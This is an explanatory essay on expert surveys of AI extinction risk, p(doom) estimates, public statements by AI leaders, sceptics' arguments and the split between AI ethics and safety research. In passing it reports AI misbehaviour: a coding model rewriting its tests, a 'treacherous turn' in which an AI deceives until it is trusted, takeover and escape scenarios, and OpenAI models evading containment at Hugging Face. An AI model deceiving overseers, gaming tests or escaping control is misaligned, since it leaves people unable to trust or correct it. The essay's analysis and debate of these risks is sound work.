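| The same from AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet the people asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The choice of average makes an even bigger difference. On the general extinction question, a journalist could accurately report either the median of 5% or the mean of 16.2%, which was higher because a minority gave very high figures.

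The wording of the question has changed other people's answers much more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording, with far lower estimates when the question included the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to probabilities, and their answers may vary less, but nobody has tested them in the same way.

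Non-response could also change the result. If 38% of respondents gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance, but only half that share of non-respondents would have done so, the true figure for everyone AI Impacts contacted would be about 22%. To limit this problem, AI Impacts paid respondents $50 and described the subject vaguely as the future of AI progress. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so people already committed to the concern can't have made up most of the sample. Some sceptics did decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined because he objected to how the survey framed its questions.

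Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. People who came to a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI were asked nearly the same question as the AI Impacts respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer before the event was around 50%.

### Why the surveys conflict

A University College London survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), seems to contradict AI Impacts. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% alignment or control. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%. The team invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers, of whom 7.6% responded, and analysed 4,260 sets of answers from the summer of 2024.

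Both results can be right, because someone may think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fake videos, which already exist. Similarly, when AI Impacts asked about 11 possible problems, the spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. So many researchers take existential risk seriously, but few rank it as their top concern.

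O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as having special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. But their own question allowed only one worry, so the 3.4% excludes anyone who would have put extinction a close second. They also didn't ask how likely anything was.

The newest large set of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which questions the same kinds of experts repeatedly over three years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on answers from May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates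 are 5% and 10%. The definition includes catastrophes that most people would survive, so the chance of extinction must be lower. It excludes a takeover that killed no one, though that would count as existential.

In June 2026 MIT Sloan described another study, in which 272 experts from industry, academia, government and civil society judged catastrophic risks from AI to be far above the levels safety standards usually allow. Even a 1% chance of catastrophe can be far above those levels, since regulators of aircraft or nuclear reactors accept only tiny chances of a disaster.

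Experts' forecasts of AI progress have not been very good. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. In 2025, the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that a mathematician at Anthropic had proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, with the company's AI. These errors don't show whether experts overestimate or underestimate the risk of extinction, though people who underestimated the speed of AI may also have underestimated its dangers.

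### What surveys miss inside the companies

None of these surveys sampled the frontier labs' own staff. Conference authors are a poor substitute because many are students or academics, while the labs keep much of their research private and employ engineers who never write papers. People in industry were also less likely to respond. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents in 2023, industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the London survey, 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations. In an earlier round of LEAP, 57 of the 277 experts came from industry, a category much wider than the frontier labs (*Wave 2*, 2025).

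The limited evidence doesn't suggest a large gap in concern between industry and universities. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* notes that in the London survey, the share naming existential risk was about the same in both. But most companies that use AI aren't trying to build superintelligence, and people who expect it soon have good reason to work at the few that are.

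In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. He was in a position to hear such conversations, but people who share a fear tend to seek one another out, so the people he heard from may not be typical.

Attitudes to the speed of AI development may have changed since 2023, when 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future and 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the two results don't measure a trend.

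### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested one explanation for the disagreement, that many AI experts have never come across the arguments. He emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mostly authors from a leading conference, and 111 answered. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

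He asked how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature:

| Idea | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI more capable than its supervisors) | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (most goals give an AI reasons to seek resources and survive) | 21% | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition (doing what a wiser humanity would want) | 8% | 77% |

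Field's abstract reports that only 21% had "heard of" instrumental convergence, which is a mistake, as his own results show.

People who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts saw future AI as a tool that people can control, much as Holden Karnofsky had in 2012, while others saw it as an agent that would develop its own drives. The two groups overlapped on some questions. Overall, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% also thought such risks were generally overstated.

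Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety ideas. His survey can't show that, because worry may also lead people to read about safety. Part of the pattern could come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who knew the vocabulary and were far more worried than the others. Most of them came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. The link was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that the risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that view. And people can accept an idea without knowing its name, since 51% agreed that advanced AI would develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

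The most direct test in the study gives the explanation little support. Each participant read a short text, such as an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment or a magazine article that didn't mention AGI, and then answered the same questions again. Opinions barely changed, whichever text they had read. This doesn't suggest that explaining the argument to sceptics would change their minds. But only 87 people reached this stage, and each read only one short text, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from longer study.

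### What people were willing to sign

Three public statements between 2023 and 2025 called for very different things. The Future of Life Institute organised the first and third, and the Center for AI Safety organised the second.

| Statement | What it asked for | Some who signed | AI company leaders who didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Laboratories should stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments should step in if they refused | Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk | Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis |
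| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | The world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, like pandemics and nuclear war | Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Hassabis | Yann LeCun |
| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support | Hinton, Bengio, Russell | Altman, Amodei, Musk |

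The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed the statement that required nothing of their companies. They may have thought that a pause or a ban would fail. But their signatures show only that they considered extinction a serious risk, not how likely they thought it was. The statement was one sentence long and gave no probability, so people who put the risk anywhere from 1% to 90% could have signed it. Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, later that year.

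Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME that March, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs. Counting signatures would leave him out, although he was more worried than almost anyone who signed.

The best evidence from inside the companies is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories include Amodei, Shane Legg, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing frontier AI development, but they don't ask anyone to slow down yet.

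The signatures show that the concern has spread well beyond the safety teams, but not what share of staff hold it. The companies together employ many thousands of people, and those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never seen the text. Signatories also wanted different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Sutskever agreed that the problem was real but warned that carrying out such measures badly could make things worse.

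### What a p(doom) figure means

Individual estimates of the risk vary widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists LeCun at 0%, Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%, and Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy near 100%. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". Evan Hubinger gives a similar estimate for the next decade.

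Sources sometimes give different figures for the same person. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) puts Hinton's estimate at 10% to 20%, not 50%. The figures in *The Economics of p(doom)* come from a list kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt frontier development.

Much of the confusion comes from the word "doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says the word can cover extinction, permanent loss of human power or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for calculating the probability. In a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow have ruined its future by then. A reporter could therefore truthfully put his p(doom) at 20% or at nearly 50%. Amodei's 25% is for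 things going "really, really badly", which need not mean that everybody dies.

Small differences in confidence at each step of the core argument also add up to large disagreements about its conclusion. If someone gives each of the five steps a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold is 59%. At 50% per step, it is 3%. Someone who arrives at the lower figure may have more doubt about every step rather than a decisive objection to one.

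Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should ignore such figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that an insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from known physics, but extinction by AI has no past cases and no accepted theory. They conclude that estimates of its probability only reflect how people feel. That seems right about the precise figures, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as zero, which would also need evidence.

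### How soon, and whether anyone should build it

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. Two months earlier, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He has become much more alarmed since 2023, when he gave takeover a 22% chance with no such time limit. His change of view carries more weight than another warning from Yudkowsky would, because he had spent years arguing against Yudkowsky's gloomier forecasts.

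His main reason is that AI may soon improve AI without much human help. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic gave the same warning in September. Most experts who have answered surveys expected something slower. In 2023 the median AI Impacts respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of matching them, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Murphy and colleagues found in 2025 that the vast majority of their experts' forecasts fell far short of the lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

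People who expect superintelligence soon still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody should build it with anything like present methods. Developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI's behaviour looks right, rather than writing its goals directly, so those goals may be only loosely related to what the developers rewarded. The book compares this to evolution, which shaped people to seek energy-rich food, yet people invented sweeteners that contain no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mistake of that kind in a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to correct it. They therefore want an international ban, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out what a treaty might look like.

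Others would accept a long delay. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its scenario of how AI could go wrong, wants countries to put off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It thinks people can't prevent superintelligence altogether but could be better prepared for it by then. Amodei wants to control the pace of development without halting it. Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in September 2026, so he evidently thinks people inside the companies can still reduce the danger.

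Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about alignment research. Yudkowsky stresses that the first attempt to align a superintelligence has to succeed, and he doubts that lessons from weak models will still hold for a system that could overpower its makers. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano replied that researchers can learn a great deal from failures in weaker systems, and that AI could help with the research before it becomes dangerous. But he doesn't think the existing methods are good enough. In a post quoted by Axios, he wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it before alignment becomes more robust.

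If Yudkowsky is right, success with today's models makes companies more confident without making superintelligence safer. Christiano's view implies that a ban that also stopped experiments on advanced models would deprive researchers of the evidence they need most. The wider profession values safety research but doesn't treat it as urgent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, and 54% called Russell's version of the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. But respondents generally didn't think that problem was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

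### Should people ever hand over the decisions?

Even people who expect alignment to succeed disagree about what should happen next. Axios reported on 25 November 2026 (*Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about letting AI make life-critical decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Altman said humans should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

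Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, according to Newsweek. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is reasonable but may not hold for long. A passenger can take back the wheel, but a country could hand its courts, power grid and army to AI systems in steps that each looked like delegating a single task. After ten years, its citizens might still have the legal right to overrule the systems but no longer understand the decisions well enough to do so.

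The idea is also much older than Anthropic. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, described an AI that wouldn't wait for instructions from humanity as it exists. People who think such an AI would govern better than humans may see handing control to it as the purpose of alignment, while others may consider that an existential catastrophe even if everybody lives comfortably, because people would have permanently given up control of their future. Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't settle this disagreement, because an AI that does what its operator wants would also take charge if the operator asked it to.

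### The case that the risk is small

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio, so unfamiliarity with the technology can't explain his disagreement with them. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on a different kind of AI. He thinks language models lack a good model of the physical world and can't plan well within it, so making them larger won't produce human-level intelligence. Many researchers have agreed with his conclusion, if not necessarily his reasons. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

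This part of LeCun's case has become harder to defend, because models have since proved famous theorems and carried out long software projects without help. His other arguments don't depend on the limits of language models. One is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. People have that wish because they evolved as social animals, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine. Yudkowsky made the same point in 2001. The usual reply is that an AI needs no such wish to seek power, because money and computers would help it achieve almost any goal. LeCun answers that designers can give an AI limits it must respect whatever its goal is. Nobody knows how to do this reliably with a language model, but he wants to replace language models with systems that have such limits built in.

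He also compares AI to the jet engine. Engineers made jet engines extremely reliable by improving real ones over decades, and nobody could have solved the safety problem before the first one existed. Legg made a similar argument in 2008 but drew a different conclusion. The comparison works if people can recover from early AI failures and build better systems, as engineers can after an aircraft crashes.

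*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that even if AI becomes very capable, its new abilities will change the world only when organisations adopt them, and that hospitals, banks and armies adopt things slowly because mistakes can do serious harm. It also argues that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI power. To seize control, an AI would need access to money, machines and institutions, and people can limit that access even if alignment fails. They can do so with methods they already use against hackers and dishonest employees, such as narrow permissions, monitoring, audits and emergency shutdowns.

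Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI that took its instructions as literally as the paperclip maximiser does would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with a large one. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is a reply to this argument, because an AI that wanted power might do the small jobs perfectly until it was given the large one. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as a serious engineering problem, but one that developers can study and guard against in ordinary systems.

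The attack on Hugging Face gives both sides some evidence. Ordinary security failed to contain OpenAI's models, but people were able to stop them and repair the damage. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries about what would happen if they couldn't. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay in which he imagines agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach would make each of those steps difficult, since banks and data centres can check who their customers are.

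The possibility of automated AI research is a harder objection for them to answer. A lab can put a new model to work on its successor the same day, without waiting for a hospital or bank to adopt it, so the delays they rely on may not apply where progress matters most. They can still argue that experiments take time and computing power, and that a much better model in a data centre has no power over anyone until people connect it to outside systems.

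## Why do many AI ethics researchers reject the framing?

Many AI ethics researchers agree with the sceptics that AI is very unlikely to escape human control in the foreseeable future. They also object to how concern about this risk has shaped discussion of AI, and some of these objections would apply even if the risk were real.

AI ethics grew out of studies of systems already in use. A well-known study from 2019 examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost and used that to measure how ill they were. Because American health care had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the software ranked Black patients lower, and fewer of them got the extra care. A safety researcher might call this a badly chosen objective, the same kind of fault that makes a coding model rewrite its tests.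 *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) says that ethics researchers tend to trace such failures to the inequality behind the data and ask whose interests the objective serves.

The quarrel between the two groups became much more visible in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. Ethics researchers had wanted restraint from AI companies for years. But *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes how many of them attacked the letter for focusing on speculative dangers and ignoring the harm the industry was already doing.

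### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The most common complaint is that attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and that the focus on extinction uses them up. A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today"; *Big bang, low bar* is a reply to it. That November, on the day the British government's AI Safety Summit opened, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, spoke at the US embassy in London about a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs. She asked, "Is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) reads the remark as a challenge to the summit's idea of safety.

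The complaint is right only if talk of extinction has some effect, such as more investment in AI or more influence for technology executives, and that effect weakens efforts against present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) question each step in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, though they accept that executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well be a distraction.

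Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group read nothing. They then rated what AI could cause, how likely that was or how much it would matter.

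The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people thought were more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This was a possible sign of distraction, but it fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

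*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments measured ordinary readers' opinions right after they read a few headlines. Critics are more worried about funders, editors and legislators, and about the effect of years of such headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same point about the result's limits.

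The evidence on lawmaking is mixed. Three of the four sessions on risks at the British summit dealt with dangers related to extinction. President Biden had issued his executive order on AI days earlier, five months after the heads of the leading labs signed the statement on extinction. Wang notes that the order covered civil rights and workers' jobs as well as biosecurity. SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, mainly addressed models that could cause mass casualties or enormous financial damage.

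It is harder to tell whether concern about extinction has drawn money away from work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, after extinction had been in the news for months, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million to DAIR, the research institute that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google. That was slightly more than its previous grant. In November, ten American foundations said they would give more than $200 million to work on present harms. AI safety has since received far more, including the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. But most of Coefficient's money comes from donors whose other main causes include global health, so if they had worried less about extinction, they might have spent more on malaria nets rather than on research into bias.

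The best figures on research itself come from *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026). Silva worked with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society, and they used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences from their titles and abstracts. Safety grew from 0.5% of the papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Across all ten conferences, ethics stayed between 5% and 7% over the same years, and the number of ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. But the share of ethics papers slipped to 4.2% at the general machine learning and language conferences, so safety may have displaced some ethics research there.

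People who fear extinction from AI also have their own reason to talk about its present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues, partly from message tests with 1,063 people, that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public. It finds that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Whose safety counts?

The second objection is about who sets the priorities. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers see the safety field as made up mostly of highly educated white men from fairly affluent, secular backgrounds, who describe their priorities as impartial concern for all humanity. A biased algorithm is unlikely to deny these men medical care or a job offer, so the AI danger that most clearly threatens them is one that threatens everyone.

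Some prominent people in the field have described other harms from AI as less important than the threat to humanity as a whole. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". When Rolling Stone asked Geoffrey Hinton about the risks Gebru had described in a paper that led to her losing her job at Google, he called the prospect of AI replacing people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Silva quotes both men and argues that by this reasoning a harm that falls on one group can never be the top priority.

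*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* raises a similar objection on behalf of poorer countries. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate today's chatbots, and asks whose livelihood people have in mind when they call extinction the most important risk.

Defenders of the framing usually reply, correctly, that extinction would also kill everyone whom discrimination harms, and that an argument is no weaker because the people who make it are alike. Somebody still has to decide which dangers to test for. According to Silva, the safety frameworks of the leading AI companies generally set thresholds for biological and other weapons, hacking and loss of control. Most set none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black people in housing or hiring; NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. A company could add such a threshold without dropping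 any of the others.

*Whose Safety?* draws on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argues that the modern West takes one kind of person, the white bourgeois man, to stand for all human beings. To see whether safety research does the same, Silva looked at whom the papers mention. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mention AI harming people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Eight of the safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Some papers found that filters meant to make language models less toxic work badly for speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem, even though the filters are a safety measure.

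The coding rules explain part of the gap. A paper about catastrophic risk alone doesn't count as mentioning harm to people, even though a catastrophe would harm many people. Research on social bias in language models usually counts as ethics by definition, as Silva acknowledges. Abstracts also leave a lot out, and even among the 4,226 ethics papers, only 77 name Black communities. At that rate, about 40 safety papers would have named them, but none did. The study shows that the two fields rarely discuss the same victims, but it can't establish the further claim that the omission comes from the safety field's intellectual roots.

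### The TESCREAL argument

That claim comes from Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres. DAIR's *TESCREAL* page says they coined the acronym in 2023 for seven ideologies that they consider a single bundle. Much of the early history of the concern runs through them:

| Ideology | Central idea | Where it appears in that history |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Technology should lift people beyond their biological limits | The journal that published Bostrom's 2002 paper |
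| Extropianism | An especially optimistic version of transhumanism | The Extropians mailing list |
| Singularitarianism | Superintelligence is coming, and people should help to bring it about | Yudkowsky's plan of 2000 |
| Cosmism | Intelligence should spread through the universe and remake it | Ben Goertzel |
| Rationalism | People can learn to reason much better | LessWrong |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and reasoning show how to do the most good | Open Philanthropy |
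| Longtermism | Improving the long-term future is a key moral priority | Bostrom's institute at Oxford |

Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build AGI and are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition", the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They say that the eugenicists' prejudices persist among the people trying to build AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps them evade accountability. They want researchers to stop trying to build AGI and instead build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test against a safety protocol.

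There is strong evidence that people carried over from the earlier communities to the later ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to the Extropians list, and the later communities shared many members and donors. There is also some evidence that ideas carried over. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists "dysgenic" pressures among the ways humanity might stagnate. This is the old eugenic worry that less talented people have more children, though he thought such pressures would work too slowly to matter. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians list in the 1990s, which contained a racist slur and a claim that Black people were less intelligent than white people.

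These cases are a good reason to ask what else the founders assumed. They are weaker evidence about the thousands of people who came later, many of whom have never read any transhumanist writing. Globaia, which published a summary of the paper, notes that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies holds all the views the paper describes. Transhumanists also usually say enhancement should be a personal choice, whereas twentieth-century eugenicists had people sterilised by force.

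Another objection is that the bundle includes people who disagree about what it is supposed to explain. Ray Kurzweil looks forward to superintelligence, Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on building it, and many effective altruists would rather give their money to malaria charities. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. Gebru and Torres answer part of this objection. As Silva summarises their argument, hope of utopia and fear of apocalypse belong together because a technology powerful enough to create paradise could also destroy humanity, and the fear then becomes a reason to build it first. That fits the founders of OpenAI quite well, but not people like Yudkowsky who want nobody to build it.

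An idea's origins also don't show that it is wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which ethics researchers use to measure racial bias. Bristow and colleagues report that people inside and outside the safety field say preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. Turing, Wiener and Good had also described the danger before there was a transhumanist movement. The origins of people's ideas matter more for judging their hopes, such as the hope that AGI would benefit everyone. Gebru and Torres do agree with Yudkowsky that companies should stop trying to build AGI.

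### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the split by searching 102,329 papers, published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 safety terms such as "reward hacking" and 102 ethics terms such as "algorithmic bias". A language model then removed papers that were about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper's score is the share of its matched terms that are safety terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75 and counts as mixed. In all, 2,874 papers matched only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of the author's papers together.

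They then linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection. Of these links, 83.1% joined two authors in the same field, a measure network researchers call "homophily". Based on the separate figures for each field, about 47 of every 100 links joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the fields. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would have joined authors in the same field.

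That breakdown has no category for mixed authors, who made up 51% of the authors in the network, so the calculation must either omit them or assign each to a side. The figure therefore can't show, as Roytburg and Miller say it does, that four-fifths of all collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. It does show that people on opposite sides seldom write papers together, but many researchers have worked on both safety and ethics. The safety terms also include "interpretability" and "testing", so many of the "safety" authors may never have thought much about extinction.

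Another of their results suggests that ethics researchers are scattered too. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, fewer than the 21.5% they would expect by chance. But such a chain connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so by this measure ethics researchers are further from one another than from safety researchers.

### Safety research without extinction

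Some researchers instead deny that extinction defines AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, which came mainly from database searches in November 2023. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example image classifiers that fail because some of their training pictures have the wrong labels. Others dealt with monitoring, attacks on models, or robots that must learn without doing anything dangerous. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh see this work as a continuation of safety engineering in aviation and medicine. They warn that tying safety to extinction may drive away researchers who don't share the fear, and lead people who find it far-fetched to resist safety measures.

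The review searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", so it was bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering. It also left out LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where discussion of extinction is most common. The review shows that a large body of safety research has no connection to extinction, but it doesn't establish what share of the field that research makes up.

Silva defined safety much more narrowly, putting the reliability of ordinary models in a separate category, and still found few papers about catastrophe. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) made up 72% of the safety papers. Only 28 papers (1.3%) were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. This count probably understates concern about extinction, since researchers who fear it often present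 their work in terms of smaller problems.

### Shared problems and failed joint work

Some researchers have tried to connect AI's present harms to existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of present AI could make other existential risks worse, so reducing those harms would also protect humanity's future. This argument gives safety researchers a reason to care about present harms, but ethics researchers may dislike having to justify work on discrimination by its effect on extinction risk.

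Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, suggest starting from shared problems instead of shared values. They collected 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers, and sorted them by the risks they discuss. Several problems turned up on both sides, though the two groups tend to ask different questions about them:

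| Problem | A typical ethics question | A typical safety question |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining what a model does | Can someone who was refused a loan understand the decision and challenge it? | Can researchers see what is happening inside the model, and control it? |
| Evaluation | Are the results fair to different groups? | Does the test reveal misuse or uncontrollable abilities? |
| Governance | Who is liable when the system hurts somebody? | Does the system stay reliable throughout its use? |
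| Training data | Did the developer take private, copyrighted or abusive material? | What has the model memorised, and how will it behave in new situations? |

The language in the titles and abstracts of safety papers has also become more like that of ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this may be partly because many researchers now use AI to help them write, which makes their styles more alike.

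The version of *Mind the Gap!* for the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) proposes joint conference tracks, reviewers from both fields, and benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists attack and treats groups fairly. Roytburg and Miller also think the fields could use each other's methods. In a case like the hospital software, safety researchers' tools might show auditors what the model had learned to predict, while interviews with patients could show what it should have predicted.

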